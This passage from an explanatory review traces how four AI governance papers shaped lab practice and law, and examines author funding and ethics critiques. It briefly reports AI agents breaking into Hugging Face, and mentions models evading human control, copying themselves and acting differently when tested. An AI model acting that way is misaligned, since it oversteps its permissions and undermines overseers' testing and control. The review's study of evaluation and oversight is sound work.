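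A scandal explains the timing of embedded assessors better than any paper does. Labs had known about the proposal for outside audits since 2020. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and NPR reported that Altman's promise came after details of the attack had shaken the field. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that ordinary tests, which examine a finished model, could not have caught the problem behind the attack because it arose much earlier in development.

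Competition also contributed, this time in favour of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The 2020 report had warned that labs might cut corners to keep up with each other, but a lab may also copy a rival's safety measure if refusing would look bad.

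The papers may have had more influence through the people who wrote them. Elizabeth Barnes, who signed the 2020 report while at OpenAI, later founded METR, and Brundage co-founded AVERI. When the labs suddenly wanted outside assessors in 2026, these organisations already had experience, methods and some idea of what access to ask for. This probably improved the response to the scandal. It also means that the auditors come from the same small network as the people who wrote the papers, which is part of what Gyges objects to.

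The 2020 report, whose lead authors included OpenAI employees, asked for just one detailed public account of the computing power used in a single project. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one. The labs had a competitive reason to refuse, and no scandal pushed them to comply, so this recommendation comes closest to testing what a paper can achieve on its own.

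## Which proposals did governments take up?

After 2023, governments adopted many of the papers' milder proposals, mainly on testing and reporting. They were slower to let officials stop a release. The United States government began doing so in June 2026, using a method not proposed in the regulation paper.

It is difficult to show that a paper caused a policy. The best evidence would be a citation in an official text. Evidence that one of the paper's authors had worked on the policy or held a post responsible for it would also help. A resemblance between a paper and a policy is weak evidence, because officials and researchers may both have borrowed from older practices. The White House documents of July 2023 and June 2026 cite none of the four papers, but such texts rarely cite research, so the missing citations are only weak evidence against influence.

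| Measure | Models covered | What it took up | Best evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | More powerful than any then released | Red teaming, bounties, information sharing | Resemblance |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reporting to government | Resemblance |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Leading models, with the companies' cooperation | Outside tests for dangerous capabilities | Coauthor in office |
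| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Those posing "systemic risk", including models above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, incident reports, safety frameworks | Coauthors helped to write the code |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Resemblance |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Those above a secret threshold of hacking ability | Government access before release | Resemblance |
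| US export controls, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | Power to stop a release | Resemblance, and a weak one |

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made their promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, about two weeks after the regulation paper appeared. Several of the promises, including red teaming and bounties, are close to recommendations from 2020. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) also lists dangers to test for, and the list resembles the one in the evaluation paper. The White House list includes cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself, which Shevlane and colleagues had called self-proliferation.

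The commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the leading models at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not require a company to test a new model about as good as GPT-4 before releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues had also focused mainly on the next generation of models.

The companies agreed to publish the results of their safety tests, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. Tim Fist, who had signed the regulation paper, said in a note from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) that there should probably be limits on distributing a model widely if people could use it to threaten national security.

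The seven companies reached their agreement only two weeks after the paper came out, so it is more likely that people at the labs brought the same ideas to both than that the paper prompted the agreement.

### Britain's summit and institute

The British government adopted the papers' term "frontier AI" early. In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held a summit on the safety of frontier AI. There, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

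The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days before the summit, described nine practices for AI companies. It attributed six of them to the White House commitments that companies had made in July. If the papers influenced this list, much of that influence probably came through those commitments.

One of the other three practices, "responsible capability scaling", resembles the regulation paper's scheme for linking risk assessments to decisions about release. The British version is more specific in some ways. A company would define its risk thresholds clearly enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It would set them cautiously, in case a model improved faster than expected, and prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards were not ready. It would tell the government when a model crossed a threshold,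 and again before releasing the model. The name, however, is closer to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had come out the month before.

In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government reported that six companies had published their own safety policies at its request, and repeated that the nine practices were not mandatory.

The British definition of "frontier AI" also differs from the one in the regulation paper. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and, like the evaluation paper's definition, does not mention danger. It was still in use in 2026, when the Center for American Progress used the same wording in its criticism of the Trump administration.

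Britain's most durable step was launching the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Within its first year or so, AISI began the kind of external pre-release testing that the evaluation paper had called for. But it depends on companies for access and cannot block a release.

### Coauthors in government

Two people who co-wrote the evaluation paper took senior posts at government institutes. Jade Leung left OpenAI and became AISI's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who was at the non-profit Alignment Research Center when he co-wrote the paper, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

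Both governments had started this work before Leung and Christiano arrived, so their appointments didn't lead to the institutes' creation but probably had more effect on what the institutes tested for and how. AISI's work is the best example of a proposal from one of the papers becoming a routine government activity, with one of that paper's authors in charge of the technical work.

### Reporting above 10²⁶ operations

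On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden made one of the regulation paper's proposals compulsory. Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any developer was known to have used. Anderljung and Korinek described what the developers had to tell the government:

- what they were training or planned to train;
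- how they would protect the model from theft;
- what red teaming had revealed about dangerous capabilities;
- whether the model met the relevant technical standards.

This gave the government the "visibility" that the regulation paper had called for, but little power to act on what it learned. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear whether anyone could stop the release. The president had emergency powers, and other agencies had powers over unfair business practices and nuclear secrets, but Congress had designed none of these for AI.

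Anderljung and colleagues also give 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold, in an appendix to the regulation paper. This is not strong evidence that the paper influenced the order, because the edition of 7 November 2023 came out a week after the order, and a round number just above the largest existing models was an obvious choice.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land (2026) recounts. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months.

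### Why fixed thresholds age

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The model in the earlier worked example, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold but below the American one.

A tenfold difference matters less than it seems, because developers use much more compute every year. Anderljung and Korinek cited an estimate that the compute behind notable models was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, it takes about 1.6 years to grow tenfold:

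log 10 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.6

People disagree about whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of compute, so a model just below a fixed threshold becomes more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, each year. They suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula as models improved on standard tests. But compute also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies and models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The right choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover all dangerous models or only the most advanced ones, and the regulation paper's definition was intended to do both.

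### Europe's binding duties

The EU's AI Act includes versions of all three building blocks in the regulation paper: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and enforcement. European negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the Act in December 2023, with special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025, companies that provide such models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

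A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and, with some exceptions, to let outside evaluators test their models.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the code than for the Act. Markus Anderljung helped draft the code, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the 2020 report and the evaluation paper, chaired one of the groups that wrote it. Many other people also took part. The Act had already fixed the main duties, including whether companies had to assess risks, but the coauthors could still shape what a proper assessment involved.

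### California and New York

California nearly enacted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. Legislators later limited the bill to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, because critics expected the original threshold to cover more and more models as prices fell. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

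Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that no research showed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues had offered it as one option without definitely recommending it.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, imposes similar duties. These laws resemble the regulation paper's proposals on disclosure and whistleblowers, but neither requires developers to get permission to train or release a model. Several labs had already published frameworks by then, so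 the legislators may have copied industry practice more than any paper.

The federal government opposed this kind of state law. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order directing White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), thought states were certain to challenge any concrete steps to carry out the order.

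### Access before release

The administration's position changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) noted that, in the same week, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

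On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other "trusted partners", whom they and the government select together. The order sets no timetable for public access.

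This definition is closer to the regulation paper's proposal than any compute threshold is, because it depends on a dangerous capability. But Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply. That is hard under the order because the government keeps the exact threshold secret, although developers can ask about a model that is still in development. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, while Anderljung and colleagues were equally concerned about biological weapons and models that evade human control.

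The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Lawfare described this disclaimer as the result of a fight over whether a voluntary system could turn into licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch pushed for the disclaimer, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks secured the 30-day limit. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the administration still had little appetite for regulating AI.

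### Licensing without a licence

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the controls to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a way around the models' safeguards that an adversary might exploit. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. In practice, the public lost access to both models until 1 July.

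On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the restriction. It received a go-ahead for a broad release on 8 July. Later that month, people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding who could use new models early, according to a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

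Conner, writing in Lawfare in October, called the result a de facto licensing system. This fairly describes its effect, since a company that ignored the government's request would have had reason to expect the same treatment as Anthropic. But the system is very different from the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues described, which a developer would get by meeting safety standards that outsiders had helped to write. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the June order invokes no statute and mentions only AI developers as partners in designing the framework. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, arguing that the administration had created an arbitrary form of licensing that operates after the fact.

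The papers probably had little to do with this. The administration acted when it did because of alarm over Mythos, and it used existing trade powers. At most, the papers had helped make "frontier model" a category that officials recognised.

### Computing for academics

The 2020 report made one recommendation directly to governments, to fund much more computing power for academics. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. California's SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster.

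The pilot closely resembles the report's proposal, but Stanford's AI institute was already campaigning for a national research cloud by March 2020, a month before the report appeared. The pilot also has much less computing power than a frontier lab uses to train a model, so it only partly meets the report's aim of letting academics test large models and check companies' figures.

### What governments left out

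None of these American, British or European measures requires a licence to train a model, the strictest option in the regulation paper. China is a partial exception. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that China's registration process has become a licensing system because the government can veto the AI products its citizens use. The system also restricts the products' output, which the 2023 proposal did not suggest.

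US law does not require audits of frontier developers. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing. Europe's outside evaluations come closer, but they test models, which is a smaller task than auditing a whole company.

Governments have also not adopted the proposed limit on how much more capable each new model may be than the last. None has enacted the proposed scheme that ties each level of risk to a fixed restriction on release. The British government recommended a similar scheme but left it voluntary. The American framework is secret, so the public cannot check whether it contains one.

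## Who paid for this work, and did the papers say so?

All four papers list where each author worked, but they give very little information about who paid for the work. Only the 2018 report names a funder. None of the four includes a statement of competing interests, in which authors list financial ties that might affect their judgement.

| Information | Brundage and colleagues (2018) | Brundage and colleagues (2020) | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues |
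|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' employers | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| Contract or earlier work for a lab | None mentioned | Wang did part of the work while at OpenAI | None mentioned | Shavit was a contractor for OpenAI |
| Grants for the paper | Future of Life Institute, "in part" | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Who paid for the workshop | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
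| Shares in a lab | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

In the 2018 acknowledgements, Brundage and colleagues credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute for part of their funding. The institute is a charity that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and its founders include Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The paper does not state the size of the grant, what it paid for, or who provided the rest of the money. Its appendix names the three research centres that organised the Oxford workshop but not who paid for it.

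In the 2020 appendix, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to be transparent about their process, and they described in detail which groups were missing from the San Francisco workshop. But they listed the 35 participants without their employers, which the 2018 report had included, and did not mention who covered the costs. OpenAI may have paid, since its staff helped to lead the project.

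### What an affiliation leaves out

Some of the disclosures leave out relevant details. Shavit's footnote in the regulation paper mentions the contract with OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI was paying for work on the paper itself. Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI last of four affiliations, without saying how much time the role took or whether it was paid.

Alan Hayes and Kevin Wolf, who also co-wrote that paper, worked at Akin Gump, a law firm that lobbies the US government. Its clients could have had a stake in how governments regulated AI. Lawyers may not be free to name their clients, but they could still disclose whether any of them develop AI.

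An author's listed affiliation can also leave out a second role. GovAI's conflict-of-interest statement named Allan Dafoe, who was by then at DeepMind, as chair of its advisory board. Dafoe, the evaluation paper's last author, signed it only as a Google DeepMind employee. The first author worked there too, and two coauthors, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, came from GovAI. If Dafoe still chaired the board in May 2023, he also helped to oversee GovAI, which tied with OpenAI for the most authors from outside Google DeepMind.

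The most important omission from the later papers is equity, meaning shares or similar rights to a company's profits. The issue didn't arise for the three OpenAI authors in 2018, because OpenAI was a non-profit and had no shares to give them. By 2023 OpenAI had a commercial arm in which employees could hold a financial stake, Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company, and Jack Clark had cofounded Anthropic. The evaluation paper gives Clark's affiliation only as "Anthropic", which doesn't show that he is a cofounder.

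It is hard to tell how a stake like this would influence an author. A licensing rule could make shares in a leading lab more valuable by keeping out rivals, or less valuable by delaying the lab's next model. Readers who knew about the shares could at least look more carefully at passages where they might matter, such as those on costs to smaller developers.

### Open Philanthropy and the 2018 coalition

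Much of the funding for authors outside the companies came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook.

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI in March 2017, a month after the Oxford workshop. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. It thought a few leading AI research companies would greatly influence how the technology turned out, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best examples.

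Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve connections between OpenAI and groups concerned about the risks of AI, and gave as an example Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded. The 2018 report was such a connection. Seven of its 26 authors gave the institute as an affiliation, three worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy. So at least 11 authors (42 percent) came from the funder or organisations it supported, compared with 12 percent who worked at a frontier lab. Readers could see all of these affiliations, but not that Open Philanthropy funded both organisations.

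When OpenAI started in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI widely. The funder, Open Philanthropy, disagreed because it thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be important for preventing misuse. Less than a year after it announced the grant, its employee Toner and several people at its grantees asked in the 2018 report whether AI researchers should publish less, which was one of the report's main topics. Names are listed in order of contribution, and Toner's is fourth.

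There are good reasons not to conclude that Open Philanthropy paid for the views in this part of the report. Clark and Dario Amodei had already attended the workshop when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. By then OpenAI had also published material closer to the funder's position, so the two organisations may have come to agree. But readers needed to know about the grant to judge how many independent groups had reached the same view.

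### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy was unusually candid about its personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei later signed one of the core papers in 2018, and Christiano signed one in May 2023.

A few months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that helped to explain a grant. Its reasons included the privacy of staff and grantees, a fair concern when a disclosure covers where people live and whom they plan to marry.

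Staff still have to report these ties internally. Open Philanthropy asks the people who investigate grants to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and anyone else who might pose a conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide which conflicts require action. This may well protect the quality of its grants, but it doesn't help someone reading a grantee's paper.

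In the regulation paper, Anderljung and colleagues thanked Karnofsky for feedback in a list that gives no affiliations. By then Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to cofound Anthropic with her brother. Few acknowledgements include this sort of detail, and comments on a draft are a small contribution, but a reader could not have known from the list that Karnofsky had a close family tie to a company the proposals would affect.

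### GovAI's donors

GovAI disclosed more about its funding than any of the four papers did about theirs. It reported that most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, and that its other institutional donors included the Waking Up Foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It promised to refuse any donation that might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. None of this appears in the regulation paper, although four of its authors, including both corresponding authors, listed GovAI as an affiliation.

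According to its EA Forum entry, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, a year before that paper. It had also received more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about four fifths of the money from these three sources. One of its grants, of $2,537,600 over two years, was for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field.

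GovAI still depended on some of the same donors in 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a $2.8 million grant, which followed another from Open Philanthropy the month before. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, an entry in a third-party database, lists $756,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year and gives Tallinn as the source. Most of that grant was matching money, which the fund pays if other donors give too.

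GovAI's rule against donations from companies is stricter than some other institutions' practice. Large technology companies founded and have helped fund the Partnership on AI, which four of the 2020 report's authors listed as an affiliation. But GovAI's rule does not cover donors who own part of a company. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Three of the five institutional donors GovAI named therefore either invested in Anthropic or distributed money from someone who had.

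These donors probably did not support AI governance research to make their shares more valuable. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Tallinn attended the workshop in Oxford and Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk. They may have invested in Anthropic to influence how companies developed AI, which was also why they gave to research institutes. Even so, a donor whose wealth depends partly on a lab can give more when the lab does well. A GovAI researcher could therefore have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success without having received money from the company.

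Dependence on one funder can be a problem even if that funder owns no shares. Open Philanthropy, explaining why its grant to OpenAI was so large, wrote that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's budget. It was comfortable with how much of OpenAI's budget it provided, but less comfortable with how much it provided at other groups working on AI risk. OpenAI could have survived losing this funder more easily than the research institutes could. An institute that depends heavily on one funder has a reason to avoid conclusions that funder would dislike, for example that catastrophic risk from AI deserves less attention than other harms.

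### What other fields ask

Medical journals have much stricter rules. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which each author discloses all support for the paper, however long ago it began. Each author also discloses other interests from the previous three years, including grants, consulting fees, travel costs, shares, and paid or unpaid board positions.

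If the four papers had included this form, filled in, readers would have learned about several of the ties described above. Amodei would probably have listed the advisory role at Open Philanthropy, and Dafoe the position at GovAI. Lab employees would have declared their shares. The form would probably not have revealed Moskovitz's or Tallinn's investments, because it covers authors' interests and not their funders'.

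Machine-learning conferences began asking for similar information more recently. Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors to disclose a paper's funding and related financial interests outside it. The four core papers were first published outside conferences and journals, so no editor asked for such a statement. This explains the omission better than a wish to conceal something, especially since many of the employers on the title pages are companies that an author with something to hide would have preferred to leave out. But authors who knew their papers might affect legislation could have added a statement voluntarily.

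### Does the money change the conclusions?

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla wrote the best-known study of technology companies' funding of academics, comparing these companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies paid for research partly to look responsible and to find scientists who would be useful to them in public debates. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies' grants could serve similar purposes, even if no company told a researcher what to write. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies.

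This shows that such ties are common, but not that they change what researchers conclude. Testing that would mean comparing how funded and unfunded researchers answer the same question, while allowing for the possibility that companies choose people who already agree with them. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because cigarette companies wanted to cast doubt on the harm their product caused, while the lab employees who signed the four papers were drawing attention to dangers in theirs. A closer parallel would be a company that admits a danger and then helps choose the remedy.

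Anderljung and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they listed regulatory capture among the risks of their proposals, and they wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before governments acted on them. But they presented capture as a risk for future regulators and did not discuss whether it applied to their own paper, where three of the six leaders worked at labs.

A financial tie does not make an argument wrong. Readers can check whether the three problems in the regulation paper are real, or whether a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. It would also have been hard to find enough qualified authors without such ties, because in 2017 few people worked on the risks of advanced AI and Open Philanthropy was trying to build the field. Excluding its grantees and the labs' employees would have removed many of the people who understood the subject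 best.

Disclosure matters more where readers have to rely on the authors' judgement. Readers cannot easily check a claim that licensing would be too burdensome for current models, or that a certain kind of audit is not yet feasible, so they have to decide how much to trust the people making it. They cannot allow for an interest they don't know about. A short statement of each author's employers, funders, board positions and any shares in a lab would have added a page or two to papers that in some cases already ran to dozens of pages.

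## What do AI ethics researchers object to?

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative work, think much of the writing on AI risk focuses on the wrong problems. They have four main objections: talk of extreme future risks draws attention away from present harms, it presents AI companies as the public's guardians, it leaves out affected communities and other disciplines, and it rests on a contested ideology. Their best-known texts are mostly about open letters, company policies and the pursuit of human-level AI rather than the four core papers, so each objection needs checking against what those papers recommend.

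### Present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund the 2018 report, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in a joint statement. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

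*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that AI already causes harm through what people and corporations do with automated systems. It says regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The argument concerns blame as well as attention, because no company has to answer today for the danger of a future machine. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

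In Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna gave examples of what they meant by real harm, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects workers to wage theft.

The statement came out before both of the 2023 core papers, so their authors had a chance to respond. Anderljung and colleagues did so briefly, writing that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI systems and that rules for frontier models would complement this work. They also suggested adapting some of their safety standards for current models.

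### How the focus narrowed

These critics would have found less to object to in the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. It opens with concerns that AI ethics researchers had raised for years, and several of its recommendations address them directly.

| | 2020 report | Evaluation paper, May 2023 | Regulation paper, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named in the introduction | Bias, loss of privacy, digital addiction, facial recognition, disinformation, worse or fewer jobs | Cyberattacks, manipulation, help with terrorism | New biochemical weapons, personalised disinformation, models that evade human control |
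| What outsiders would check | Whether systems are safe, secure, fair and private | Whether a model could cause extreme harm, and whether it is inclined to | Whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how well people can control it |
| Place of present harms | Central to several recommendations | Mostly left to existing tests | Urgent, but mainly a matter for other policies |

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) opened with several questions, including a user's question about whether a translation service would keep sensitive documents private. It made a separate recommendation on privacy tools, and the bounties it proposed covered bias as well as safety. In "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023), Shevlane and colleagues mentioned tests for gender and racial bias as part of an existing "toolbox", which they wanted to extend to extreme risks.

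"Model evaluation for extreme risks" had a reasonable argument for its narrow focus, because few tests for such risks existed. It also cited work by Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of AI systems, on models that don't work as intended, which it left out of scope. But "Frontier AI Regulation", published two months later with seven of the same authors, made a similar choice, and readers who knew this literature mainly from 2023 would have seen little about discrimination.

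The four papers do not show a steady move away from present harms, however, because the 2018 report dealt only with deliberate attacks. The 2020 report is the exception, as it covered fairness and privacy alongside safety and security. It said that its authors' backgrounds had influenced this choice of topics. Concerns about present and extreme harms also overlap, since Shevlane and colleagues counted a serious decline in the quality of public debate as a possible extreme harm.

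### Sara Hooker on compute thresholds

Sara Hooker signed the 2020 report while at Google Brain and the regulation paper while at Cohere For AI. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the compute thresholds governments had adopted "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Some of Hooker's reasons are technical. Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains from more time to reason, as o1 showed two months later. Researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as a threshold.

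Hooker also made a version of the ethics researchers' first objection. In July 2024 no model in use had reached the American threshold, and only a handful would reach the European one. Yet much smaller models produce toxic text and can leak personal data memorised in training. Governments were short of technical staff, and the thresholds directed their scrutiny towards models that mostly did not exist. Hooker wanted governments to say openly which future risks justified this focus. Cohere warned in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, that thresholds could divert people working on AI safety from "near-term, real-world risks".

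Hooker still saw a role for thresholds and recommended one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of the models released each year. Hooker also recommended replacing compute as the only criterion with an index of several measures. Hooker's position is closer to the regulation paper than it first appears, because that paper presented compute only as a starting point. Hooker disagreed more with the governments that wrote a fixed number into their rules.

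In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a key tool for regulating general-purpose AI. They accepted that thresholds are not enough by themselves, and said regulators could supplement them with tests of what a model can do. A regulator can measure compute fairly easily and then look more closely at the models above the threshold. This defence works if the government does look more closely and other officials deal with the models below the threshold.

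The objection that compute thresholds cover almost no models will soon be out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations, and 81 of those would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators might then have too many models to examine, which strengthens Hooker's case for a threshold that changes over time.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

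Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first objection on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

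The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

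In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect.

This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about governments and funders. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a regulator with ten engineers has to choose what they will work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

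Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises and looked for signs of distraction in politics and business. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future, all of which distracts from present harms. Co-author Carina Prunkl had signed the 2020 report, and co-author Risto Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute.

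Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than talk of extinction does. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues did accept some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning its training data, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

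These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, so the claim that concern about extinction keeps them from acting on present harms looks wrong. They might still have done more about present harms if nobody had talked about extinction, but that would be hard to measure. It is plausible but untested that concern about extinction diverts some money and expert time from present harms.

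### Companies as guardians

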